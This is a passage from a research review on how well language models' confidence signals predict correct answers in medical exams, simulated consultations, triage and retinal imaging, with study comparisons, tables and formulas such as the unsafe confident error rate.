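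Token probability was also overconfident. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, so even an answer with a token probability of 97% falls in the doubtful group. GPT-4o was well calibrated on both signals, with an adaptive calibration error below 10%, but Phi-3-Mini's error exceeded 40%. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10, the same score it would have received by stating 89% on every question.

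Token probability kept its advantage on questions from India, Taiwan, mainland China and France, though the advantage shrank for small models on the mainland Chinese set. On that set, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 (0.54–0.59) for Phi-3-Mini. Bentegeac and colleagues suspect that the small models saw too little Chinese text in training.

### Sample consistency for free-text answers

A patient's question has no lettered answer options, so measuring sample consistency requires comparing whole answers by meaning. Suppose a patient becomes suddenly breathless a week after surgery and the model must name the most likely cause. The calculation has four steps.

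1. Send the same question ten times in separate conversations, with random sampling switched on. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the likeliest next token, so the replies would be almost identical.
2. Reduce each reply to its final diagnosis. Say the results are "pulmonary embolism" four times, "PE" once, "blood clot in the lung" once, "pneumonia" twice, "heart failure" once and "collapsed lung" once.
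3. Group the diagnoses that mean the same thing. A common test is whether each of two answers implies the other, and a second language model usually makes that judgement. The first three phrases form one group of six.
4. Take the largest group as the answer and its share as the score, here 0.6.

Semantic entropy uses the same groups. For shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.09 (in natural logarithms). If a program compared only the exact words, the largest share would drop to 0.4 and the entropy would rise to 1.61, so the model would look less certain than it was.

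The grouping step can separate two answers that a doctor might treat as one. "Massive pulmonary embolism" implies "pulmonary embolism", but the reverse is not true, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other puts them in different groups.

The other drawback is the extra computation. Generating ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them requires more model calls. Fifteen replies, the number used in one early study, form 105 pairs if every pair is compared. Ten replies also produce scores only in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse to tell 95% from 99%.

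*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) had Google's Flan-PaLM generate 41 answers to each MedQA question, then withheld the questions whose answers agreed least. With 45% of the questions withheld, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

Savage and colleagues (2025), whose study Testoni and Calixto used as a starting point, compared sample consistency with token probability and stated confidence on open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all now old, and physicians graded the answers. Overall, consistency was best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When GPT-4 counted the matching answers, AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.74. A variant that needed less computation turned each answer into a list of numbers and measured how close the lists were. Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.79, but its scores were nearly all between 0.8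 and 1.0 and would need post-hoc calibration. Stated confidence did better than consistency for Llama 3 on diagnosis, as did token probability for Llama 2 on treatment.

High agreement among a model's sampled answers can also be misleading. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models on questions designed to require flexible reasoning and found that sample consistency overestimated their accuracy, even for the strongest models tested.

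### Differences between specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions, 870 from six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and 940 from five less common fields, such as occupational therapy. They sorted the questions into six types, including diagnosis, treatment and procedures. The models wrote out an answer that included the letter of an option, and for semantic entropy they did so ten times with the options shuffled. Grouping the answers was simple because those that chose the same option counted as the same.

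Semantic entropy gave the best combination of calibration and discrimination. In a repeat of the experiment with more random sampling, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Stated confidence and the probability of the whole answer did worse overall.

Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, are reasoning models. They were often the most accurate, but their advantage over an ordinary model of similar or larger size depended on the subject:

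| Accuracy on | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 75.0% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| Occupational therapy | 87.0% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| Diagnosis questions | 79.0% | 83.9% | 84.8% |
| Procedure questions | 68.6% | 63.1% | 61.7% |

The models' uncertainty estimates also varied across specialties. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the lowest calibration error in about half of them. In paediatrics, however, it was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (89% against 85%) but worse calibrated, with a borderline p value of 0.05. Each common specialty had only 145 questions, so an accuracy near 85% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The gap in infectious diseases is large enough to take seriously, but rankings based on differences of a few points are unreliable.

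An appendix covers three OpenAI models, using only semantic entropy. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and 0.50 in speech-language pathology, where it answered 31% of the questions correctly. The appendix also lists a very low calibration error for speech-language pathology, which is inconsistent with the accuracy and AUROC, so the calibration figures for these models are best set aside.

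Boie and colleagues also found that calibration differed between specialties. Averaged across their six models, ECE was 0.041 for dermatology and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. They suggested that dermatology may be better represented in training data and have clearer answers, but they did not test this or control for difficulty. A hospital would need figures for its own specialty, since a pooled score would hide a difference of this size.

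Testoni and Calixto also tried to estimate uncertainty from the reasoning text. For the two reasoning models, they counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait", then fitted a simple regression to 40% of the questions to predict correctness. On the remaining 60%, the regression performed nearly as well as semantic entropy while using only one reply per question. Longer reasoning was associated with more errors in both models, but "Wait" was associated with incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1-70B and correct answers from s1.1-32B. The method therefore has to be fitted separately to each model, and it requires the raw reasoning text, which OpenAI does not return.

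### Confidence as a consultation unfolds

In a consultation, the evidence arrives gradually. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* simulates this with 171 cases from the synthetic dataset DDXPlus, turned into dialogues; 231 doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD; and 181 MedQA cases with the answer options removed. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 had to name a diagnosis after seeing about 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each case. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the amount of information.

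Stated confidence did unexpectedly well on the dialogues, where it ranked answers better than the listed alternatives, but it came last on the MedQA cases. With GPT-4.1, its correlation with accuracy was at least 0.98 on all three datasets. The benchmark computes this correlation from six pairs of averages, one for each information level, so it shows only that confidence rises with accuracy as more case information is provided. A count of the sentences in the record would correlate with accuracy nearly as well. AUROC, which compares individual answers, was only 0.63 to 0.68 for stated confidence on the dialogues.

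Stated confidence was also unstable. The researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase one or two turns of a DDXPlus dialogue, then added the paraphrase to the end of the dialogue. The paraphrase contained no new facts, yet Llama-3.1's stated confidence varied about three times as much as its average token probability.

The same researchers propose a method called MedConf, which retrieves medical texts about the proposed diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms, and marks each as supported by, missing from or contradicted by the patient's account. The model then turns this list into a confidence score. MedConf's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, higher than the best existing method's on every dataset. In simulated consultations, a program asked questions until its confidence passed a threshold. It reached 36% accuracy with either MedConf or ordinary stated confidence, but needed about 18 utterances with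 MedConf and 25 with stated confidence. With average token probability, it stopped after about five utterances and was right 24% of the time. These results come from MedConf's developers and from virtual patients, and 36% accuracy is far too low for clinical use.

### Why the studies disagree on the best signal

The table compares AUROCs. For *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* it uses the best method of each kind as the benchmark lists them.

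| Source and task | Token probability | Sample consistency | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues: a letter only | 0.70–0.87 | not tested | 0.51–0.70 |
| Testoni and Calixto: written answer with a letter | lower | 0.67–0.90 | lower |
| *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*: dialogues, Llama-3.1 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.64–0.67 |
| The same: dialogues, GPT-4.1 | not available | 0.59–0.62 | 0.63–0.68 |
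| The same: MedQA without options, Llama-3.1 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| The same: MedQA without options, GPT-4.1 | not available | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Much of the conflict over token probability arises because researchers use the term for different measures. Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of one letter, while Testoni and Calixto used the probability of a written answer. When Bentegeac and colleagues scored the whole reply instead of the letter, the AUROC for Llama 3.1-70b fell from 0.84 to 0.77 on the same questions.

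*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* gives an example of how averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty in longer answers. Llama-3.1 wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which it writes as five tokens. The model was very unsure of the first token, "Ant", but the rest of the term was almost inevitable after that, so the average probability was 0.754, which is high for a wrong diagnosis. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, also argue that token-level signals are poorly suited to diagnosis, although Testoni and Calixto note that Gao and colleagues tested only a few older models.

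The task probably explains why stated confidence does better on the dialogues. Given only "fever", a model may answer "flu" ten times out of ten because flu is common in its training data, so sample consistency is high even though several diseases are possible. A model asked for its confidence can take into account how little information it has about the patient. The benchmark paper explains consistency's weakness this way but does not test the explanation. The margins are also small, between 0.01 and 0.06 in AUROC, and are reported without intervals.

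In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, stated confidence and token probability were both better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct in more accurate models, but token probability remained much better than stated confidence even for GPT-4o. On image questions, Byun and colleagues found that confidence estimated from repeated sampling was better calibrated than stated confidence.

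For multiple-choice questions, the token probability of the answer letter is clearly better than stated confidence. For free text, sample consistency is a reasonable first choice when the case is complete, but its advantage over stated confidence is smaller and less regular. None of these studies compares all three signals on the same questions with a current commercial model, and restricted access to token probabilities makes that comparison difficult.

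### Why stated numbers cluster near the top

All nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested usually stated a confidence above 80%, in multiples of five. The median was 90% for Llama 3.1-70b and 100% for GPT-3.5. Some of this confidence is justified, since a model that gets 89% of the questions right should usually be confident. But stated confidence hardly drops on the questions a model gets wrong.

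The models contain information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. GPT-3.5's stated confidence ranked answers barely better than chance, while the token probability from the same replies reached 0.70. So some of the failure comes from turning an internal signal into words, but not all of it, because token probabilities were also too high, with medians from 93% to 100%.

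The way a model is asked for its confidence may affect how confident it says it is. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 63% when Omar and colleagues made it divide 100 points among the options, but was usually above 80% when Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a single number. The two studies used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive. Confirming the effect would require testing both requests on the same model with the same questions.

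Explanations for why models favour high numbers are conjecture. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that models copy the way people express confidence, and that training text is full of numbers used figuratively to exaggerate. Omar and colleagues suggest that models may be more confident about topics with a lot of training data. Boie and colleagues propose that each company's training leads its models to use the 0–100 scale differently, but say they did not test this. Comparing a model before and after each stage of its training would help distinguish between these explanations.

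### What examination questions leave out

Each examination question has one right answer, and the options are usually listed. In clinical practice, two treatments may both be acceptable, and there is no list certain to include the correct diagnosis. Models may perform worse without that structure. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested free-text answers for patients, the correlation between self-rated certainty and accuracy was at most 0.124, and the models expressed high confidence in 88% of their most serious errors.

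Most questions also supply all the information needed to answer them. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that real care "involves uncertainty, evolving information and stepwise decision-making". The consultation benchmark covers some of this by truncating cases, but questions that lack essential facts or a correct option need separate tests.

MedQA and MedMCQA are public, so models may have seen the questions and answers during training. That would raise accuracy, and it could also make confidence look like a better guide to correctness. A model would be both right and sure on questions it had memorised, which would make its errors on the others easier to pick out. These gains would not carry over to a new patient, whose case the model has not seen. Omar and colleagues reworded the questions, but this offers limited protection because they kept every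 clinical detail and answer option.

High scores also leave too few wrong answers to show where a model's confidence is unreliable. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of the US licensing questions correctly in a recent *Nature Medicine* study. At that rate, a set of 2,522 questions would contain only about 66 errors, or about three per specialty if they were spread evenly over 20 specialties.

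None of these studies followed patients. They can show that a model's stated confidence of 95% is unreliable on written questions, but not whether a doctor would have acted on it or whether anyone would have been harmed. Those outcomes depend on the treatment threshold and on how people respond to the number.

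## Questions that call for doubt

On an ordinary examination question, the best answer is a firm, correct choice. Some researchers write or alter questions so that the better answer is to express less certainty, list several diagnoses, ask for more information or abstain. Many of these tests count only errors, though, and a wrong answer shows little about expressed doubt unless researchers also record the confidence expressed in it.

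### Warnings without new facts

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer 500 MedMCQA questions and give a confidence score with each answer. They asked each question once as written and three more times with warnings of different strengths. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest was that the information might not support a definite diagnosis and that the model should answer cautiously.

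They also measured what they call the Unsafe Confident Error Rate (UCER). This is the share of all answers that are wrong and carry a stated confidence at or above a cut-off $\tau$, which the study set at 80%:

$$\text{UCER}_\tau = \frac{|\{i : \hat y_i \neq y_i,\ c_i \ge \tau\}|}{n}.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $y_i$ the right answer, $c_i$ the stated confidence and $n$ the number of questions. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and states at least 80% confidence on 15 of those, its UCER is 15%. The formula divides by the number of all answers, not just the wrong ones, so a very accurate model can have a low UCER even if it states high confidence in every wrong answer.

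The table compares the unaltered questions with those that carried the strongest warning.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | UCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
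| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

(The paper's ECE values are missing here because some of GPT-4o's are smaller than its overconfidence gap, which is impossible if both come from the same answers.)

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to take in signals of uncertainty. This half of the study doesn't support that conclusion very well. The warnings changed none of the facts in the cases and accuracy barely moved, so good calibration did not require lower confidence. The results without a warning are more worrying. Confidence was at least 80% on about five in six of GPT-4o's wrong answers, nearly all of Mistral-7B's, and only one in five of GPT-5's.

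The warnings reduced confident errors in GPT-4o-mini by about a third, although its mean confidence fell by only four points. Because the cut-off is sharp, lowering a score from 80% to 75% is enough to remove an error from the count.

### Questions without their right option

In a second experiment, the same researchers replaced the right option in every question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted that choice as a correct abstention and every other choice as an error.

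| Model | Abstained | Mean stated confidence | UCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

(Llama's figures are approximate. Elsewhere the paper gives it fewer wrong answers in total than confident wrong answers.)

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence was 12 points lower than in the first experiment. It reported at least 80% confidence on 23% of its wrong answers, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 would therefore have given users more warning through its confidence scores but less through abstention.

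Token probability would have revealed Llama's uncertainty. The average probability of its chosen letter was 28%, barely above the 25% expected from an even split across four options, yet its stated confidence was 97%. GPT-4o's token probability was 88%, slightly higher than its stated confidence, so it would have given no extra warning. The study has no token probabilities for GPT-5.

Each case still included all its facts, although the paper describes this as missing clinical information. A doctor who knew the answer would notice that it was not listed and might hesitate to choose an option citing a problem with the information in the question. The awkward wording of that option may partly explain the low abstention rates.

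Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using "None of the other answers" as the replacement. They altered 100 MedQA questions, had a clinician check whether the new option was correct, and used only 68 of the questions in the test. Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe no such check, so some of their "hallucinated" answers may have been defensible second choices.

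All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost 18, 23 and 25 right answers in some order, but the article's text and table disagree about which results belong to which model. GPT-4o therefore got between 49% and 62% of the altered questions right, well above its 38% rate of correct abstention in the other study. The two studies also used different questions and prompts, so the wording of the replacement option is only one possible reason for the gap.

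Bedi and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns more than on medical reasoning. They may be right, but a model could also avoid "none of the above" because it has learned that this is seldom the right choice in examinations. No physicians took the altered test, so we don't know how much their accuracy would fall. The models failed to reject the listed answers, but the study did not record confidence, so it can't show whether they expressed any doubt while choosing one.

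Both experiments would also give a perfect score to a model that always picked the replacement option, although it would be useless in practice. A fairer test would offer the same option on unaltered questions too and count how often the model abstained when it should have answered.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) lets models abstain on ordinary questions. Phi-4, a fairly small open model from Microsoft, abstained on only 1.4% of them and answered about 43% wrongly. After the researchers altered the questions, it abstained on between 3.9% and 9.9%, depending on whether the prompt included worked examples. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, never abstained on more than 1.4%.

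Altering the questions changed Phi-4's probabilities more clearly than it changed how often the model abstained. The researchers used the probabilities in conformal inference to build a set of possible answers for each question. Without an abstention option or worked examples, the average set grew from 3.3 to 3.9 answers after the alterations, while accuracy fell from 55% to 45%. A program that monitored set size could have passed more of these questions to a person, even though the model seldom abstained.

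Griot and colleagues (2025) used the MetaMedQA test to argue that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of what they know, that reliable medical reasoning requires. The preprint *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyses the test with GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5 on 1,373 items. It distinguishes four abilities that may not go together: giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, noticing that the right option is missing, recognising that an answer is unknown, and abstaining. On the questions without a right option, GPT-5 rarely abstained but did lower its confidence, which is a good reason to treat these abilities separately.

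### Familiar cues that mislead

A patient on blood thinners who becomes drowsy may have a brain bleed. One question in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes such a patient who was born without a brain, which rules out a brain bleed. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible because the patient had an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The better choice was to find out more, since the drowsiness might have been long-standing.

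The researchers wrote 100 questions of this sort. Each contains a cue that usually leads to one answer, but either another fact in the question makes that answer wrong or there is too little information to justify it. In 53 of them, one option is to seek more clinical data. The researchers included a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

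Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% each, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. The study used versions available up to December 2024, so these models are now old. The questions were hard for the physicians too. On 20 of them, most of the physicians were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those and consistently wrong on eight.

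The researchers judged the top models overconfident from how consistent their answers were across repeated runs, and did not ask the models how sure they were. They ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which makes answers more alike, so some of the agreement came from the set-up. The study does show that these models often repeated the same wrong answer. A user might have seen hedges in those answers. The study also did not measure whether the physicians were better at knowing when they were wrong.

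### Cases revealed in stages

A doctor meeting a new patient usually starts with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Test results then shorten the list. A model that names one disease at the start and doesn't revise its answer may turn out to be right, but it has expressed more certainty than the evidence justified.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 21 models 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case gave symptoms and examination findings, then laboratory results, with questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and management along the way. The researchers ran each case three times, producing 16,254 responses. Medical students compared the models' free-text answers with the manual's lists of right and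 wrong options.

The headline result depends on how the study defined failure. A model failed a question unless its answer included every right option and excluded every wrong one. By this rule, failure rates often exceeded 80% for differential diagnosis but were below 40% for the final diagnosis (HealthDay, 2026).

Press accounts misrepresented these figures. Business Standard reported that chatbots "misdiagnosed medical conditions in over 80 per cent of early clinical cases", but the study also counted a model as failing if it listed four of five plausible diseases, including the one the patient had. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a news release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work, more accurately described the outcome as a failure to produce an appropriate differential. It also said that every model reached the correct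 final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the failure rates that HealthDay described only as below 40%, unless the 90% figure comes from a more lenient measure.

Rao and colleagues' other results suggest there was one. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90% across the models, and in their regression, accuracy was about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis. These figures must include partial credit, because models that scored below 20% on one of five question types could not otherwise have reached the combined scores the study reports.

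Suppose a question lists ten diseases and a model has an 85% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. Its chance of judging all ten correctly is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%, so under the strict rule it would fail about 80% of such questions.

The study's summary measure, PrIME-LLM, has a similar effect. It plots accuracy on the five question types as a five-sided shape and compares its area with that of a perfect score. For accuracies $a_1$ to $a_5$, in order around the shape, this works out as

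$$\text{PrIME-LLM} = \frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}.$$

PrIME-LLM multiplies pairs of accuracies, so a model with 90% accuracy on all five types scores 0.81, and one with 80% scores 0.64. This spreads the scores out, which explains much of why PrIME-LLM seems to separate the models better than plain accuracy does. The two measures ranked the models almost exactly the same, with a correlation of 0.98.

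Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on one answer too early. The failure rate they report can't establish this, because a list fails whether it has one disease too many or one too few. Business Standard concluded nearly the opposite, that models come up with many possibilities and struggle to rank them. We would need separate counts of missing and extra diagnoses to decide between these accounts, and neither count would show how much confidence the model placed in each disease.

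*Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found the same weakness on early questions. ChatGPT scored 77% on final diagnoses and did worst on initial differentials. Rao and colleagues used much newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, but left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the results. They did not measure confidence or compare the models with clinicians.

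Models score higher when the correct diagnosis counts anywhere in their list. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues tested o1 on 143 difficult published cases. The model listed the correct disease in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%. This scoring rule rewards long lists, which are more likely to include the correct disease but would fail under Rao and colleagues' rule.

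*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by the physician allenlimd of the *Science* study, makes a similar objection to the study's comparison on treatment decisions, where the model scored 89% and physicians 34%. The marking scheme added points for 22 items and took none away for unnecessary or wrong tests, so an answer that listed everything did well. In real emergency cases, the model identified the diagnosis at triage 67% of the time, compared with 50% to 55% for two attending physicians. This result is harder to attribute to long lists, and it is a reason not to conclude from Rao and colleagues that models are always weak when information is scarce.

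Models generally diagnose more accurately when they have more information. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested models on 104 difficult cases in three stages. The best model's first choice was right in 42% of cases after the history and physical examination, and in 56% once basic laboratory and imaging results were available. If calibrated, that model would have given its first choice an average confidence of about 42% at the start, but the comparison covered only accuracy.

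*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked models' confidence in simulated oral examinations, where the models requested information and revised their diagnoses. Models whose confidence changed more, in either direction, tended to improve more in accuracy. The direction of the change correlated with accuracy only for DeepSeek and Llama, whose confidence rose mainly when they moved towards the right diagnosis. If a model's confidence rises just as readily when it moves towards a wrong diagnosis, the rise gives a doctor no reason to trust the new answer.

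### Judging what a new finding changes

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess judgement under uncertainty. The examinee reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then receives a new finding and rates how it changes the case for that diagnosis or treatment. The scale typically has five steps, from "much less likely" to "much more likely". *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains that the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts because such situations are too ambiguous for a single right answer.

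Under the usual scoring rule, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit. Any other answer earns credit in proportion to its support:

$$\text{credit}(k) = \frac{n_k}{\max_j n_j},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of panel members who chose answer $k$. Suppose a woman is breathless after surgery, the diagnosis in question is pulmonary embolism, and the new finding is a normal oxygen level. If six of ten experts choose "less likely", three "no change" and one "much less likely", these answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17. An examinee who reacts too strongly to the finding loses most of the credit, even though the direction was right.

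Specialists don't usually score near 100% on such a test. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), students averaged 52, residents 71 and specialists 77.

McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 of these questions from ten medical datasets and compared their scores with those of 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covers four models, of which GPT-4o scored highest at 63.6%, and the published version covers ten. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 led with 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 63.9%, DeepSeek-R1 at 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

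The models chose the ends of the scale too often and did not recognise findings that should have changed nothing. This pattern comes closer to measuring expressed confidence than the scores or a count of wrong diagnoses, because choosing "much more likely" is a statement about certainty. It supports the view that models overreact to new evidence, at least compared with experts.

PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. In the preprint, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored below GPT-4o, which fits that idea, but o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest. Testing the explanation would require comparing the same model with and without that training.

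The expert panel's judgment is also only a proxy for the truth. A model that weighed a finding correctly would lose marks if most of the panel overestimated its importance. Agreement with experts therefore can't replace a measure of calibration, which compares confidence with what turned out to be the case.

### Doubt lost in rewriting

Doctors may also ask a model to summarise or revise a record that already contains doubt. If the model changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the next reader will think the diagnosis is settled. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests this with 1,200 clinical documents, in which 9,184 statements are labelled with one of five levels of certainty.

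Each of the three models preserved the original level of uncertainty in fewer than half of the statements. They dropped some findings altogether, especially when revising, and turned about two in five of the statements they kept into definite claims. A more careful prompt helped slightly.

The cause may be partly that models have trouble interpreting hedges. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge certainty directly, it told broad categories apart but had trouble with "probable" and "possible". It put two statements in the right order 86% of the time, and five statements in exactly the right order 48% of the time. The second result is better than it looks, because ordering five statements involves ten pairwise comparisons. If each were independently right 86% of the time, all ten would be right only 22% of the time.

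The test directly measures expressed uncertainty, but the uncertainty is that of the clinician who wrote the record. A model could preserve every hedge in a referral letter and still be overconfident in its own diagnosis.

### Triage by a consumer product

Patients usually use these models through a product, whose advice can imply certainty without a number or a hedge. Telling someone to see a doctor within two days implies that an emergency is unlikely. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on written scenarios and found that in 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

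The system recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Its failures included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and impending respiratory failure, for which it advised evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. Both can look less dramatic at first, so doubt would have been most valuable there. Even a fairly small chance of either condition justifies sending the patient to hospital under the treatment-threshold argument, because missing a case does far more harm than an unnecessary visit.

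The 52% figure measures wrong recommendations. It doesn't measure how firmly the chatbot worded them, or whether it told patients which changes in their symptoms should send them to hospital sooner. A general reminder to consult a doctor would not have solved the problem, because a reminder that appears under every answer can't help a patient tell which answers are dangerous.

### From written cases to consultations

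The tests differ in whether they recorded any form of certainty, and several of them used models that are now old.

| Test | Models, or the most recent of them | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4o | Stated confidence, token probability, abstention |
| Inflexible reasoning | o1, DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, sample consistency |
| Bedi and colleagues | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy only |
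| *Knowing When to Abstain* | Phi-4, MedGemma-4B | Accuracy, abstention, size of answer sets |
| Rao and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Accuracy only |
| Script concordance | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | Size of the shift in judgement |
| *Possible or Definite?* | Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | Hedges kept or lost |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Triage errors |

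GPT-5 is the only recent top-range model here with results for stated confidence on altered questions, and those results come from a single study of 500 questions. Its lower rate of confident errors is encouraging, but the same study found that it picked a wrong option four times out of five when the correct one had been removed.

None of these rates carries over directly to a clinic. Researchers who study doubt fill their tests with cases that call for it, and in some tests every question is a trap. In a general practice, many questions are routine, and a model that abstained often enough to pass such a test might send too many patients to an overworked doctor. To estimate how often abstaining would help and how often it would be needless, researchers need a sample that includes each kind of question as often as patients ask it.

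Seeking more information also has no drawbacks in a multiple-choice test. In practice, another scan does have drawbacks, so a model that always chooses to seek more data would be of little help in a clinic, even though it would look prudent in the test.

Susana Manso García, a general practitioner, reviewed Rao and colleagues' work for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*. She pointed out that written cases leave out the interaction between doctor and patient. Whoever writes a case has already decided which symptoms matter and described them in medical terms. A real patient may forget the important symptom, mention it at the end or change the story when asked again, and a doctor can often resolve the doubt with one more question. She also noted that the cases were public, so the models may have seen them in training, and that marking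 by medical students introduces some subjectivity.

Written cases also come with an answer key. But in general practice, some patients recover before anyone finds out what was wrong with them, so nobody can judge whether the model's first guess, or its confidence in that guess, was right.

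## Uncertainty estimates in retinal imaging

A model's confidence is easier to check on a retinal photograph than in a consultation, because specialists can grade the same image that the model receives. Researchers have tested uncertainty estimates on such photographs since at least 2017, years before chatbots accepted images. Nearly all of that work concerns image classifiers, not language models. A classifier returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "disease" and "healthy". It writes no text, so it gives no hedges or reasons, and researchers compute its confidence from the probabilities.

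### Why retinal screening became a test bed

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness, and many patients have it without noticing symptoms. Several countries therefore run screening programmes that photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Specialists grade each photograph from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (abnormal new vessels or bleeding in front of the retina), and patients with grade 2 or above need to see an ophthalmologist.

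Researchers have large numbers of labelled photographs to work with. *Color Fundus Photography Analysis* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews public collections, which grew from 1,200 photographs in Messidor (2008) to 88,696 in EyePACS (2015), a diabetic retinopathy set from a competition on the website Kaggle. AIROGS, a more recent glaucoma set, has 113,893.

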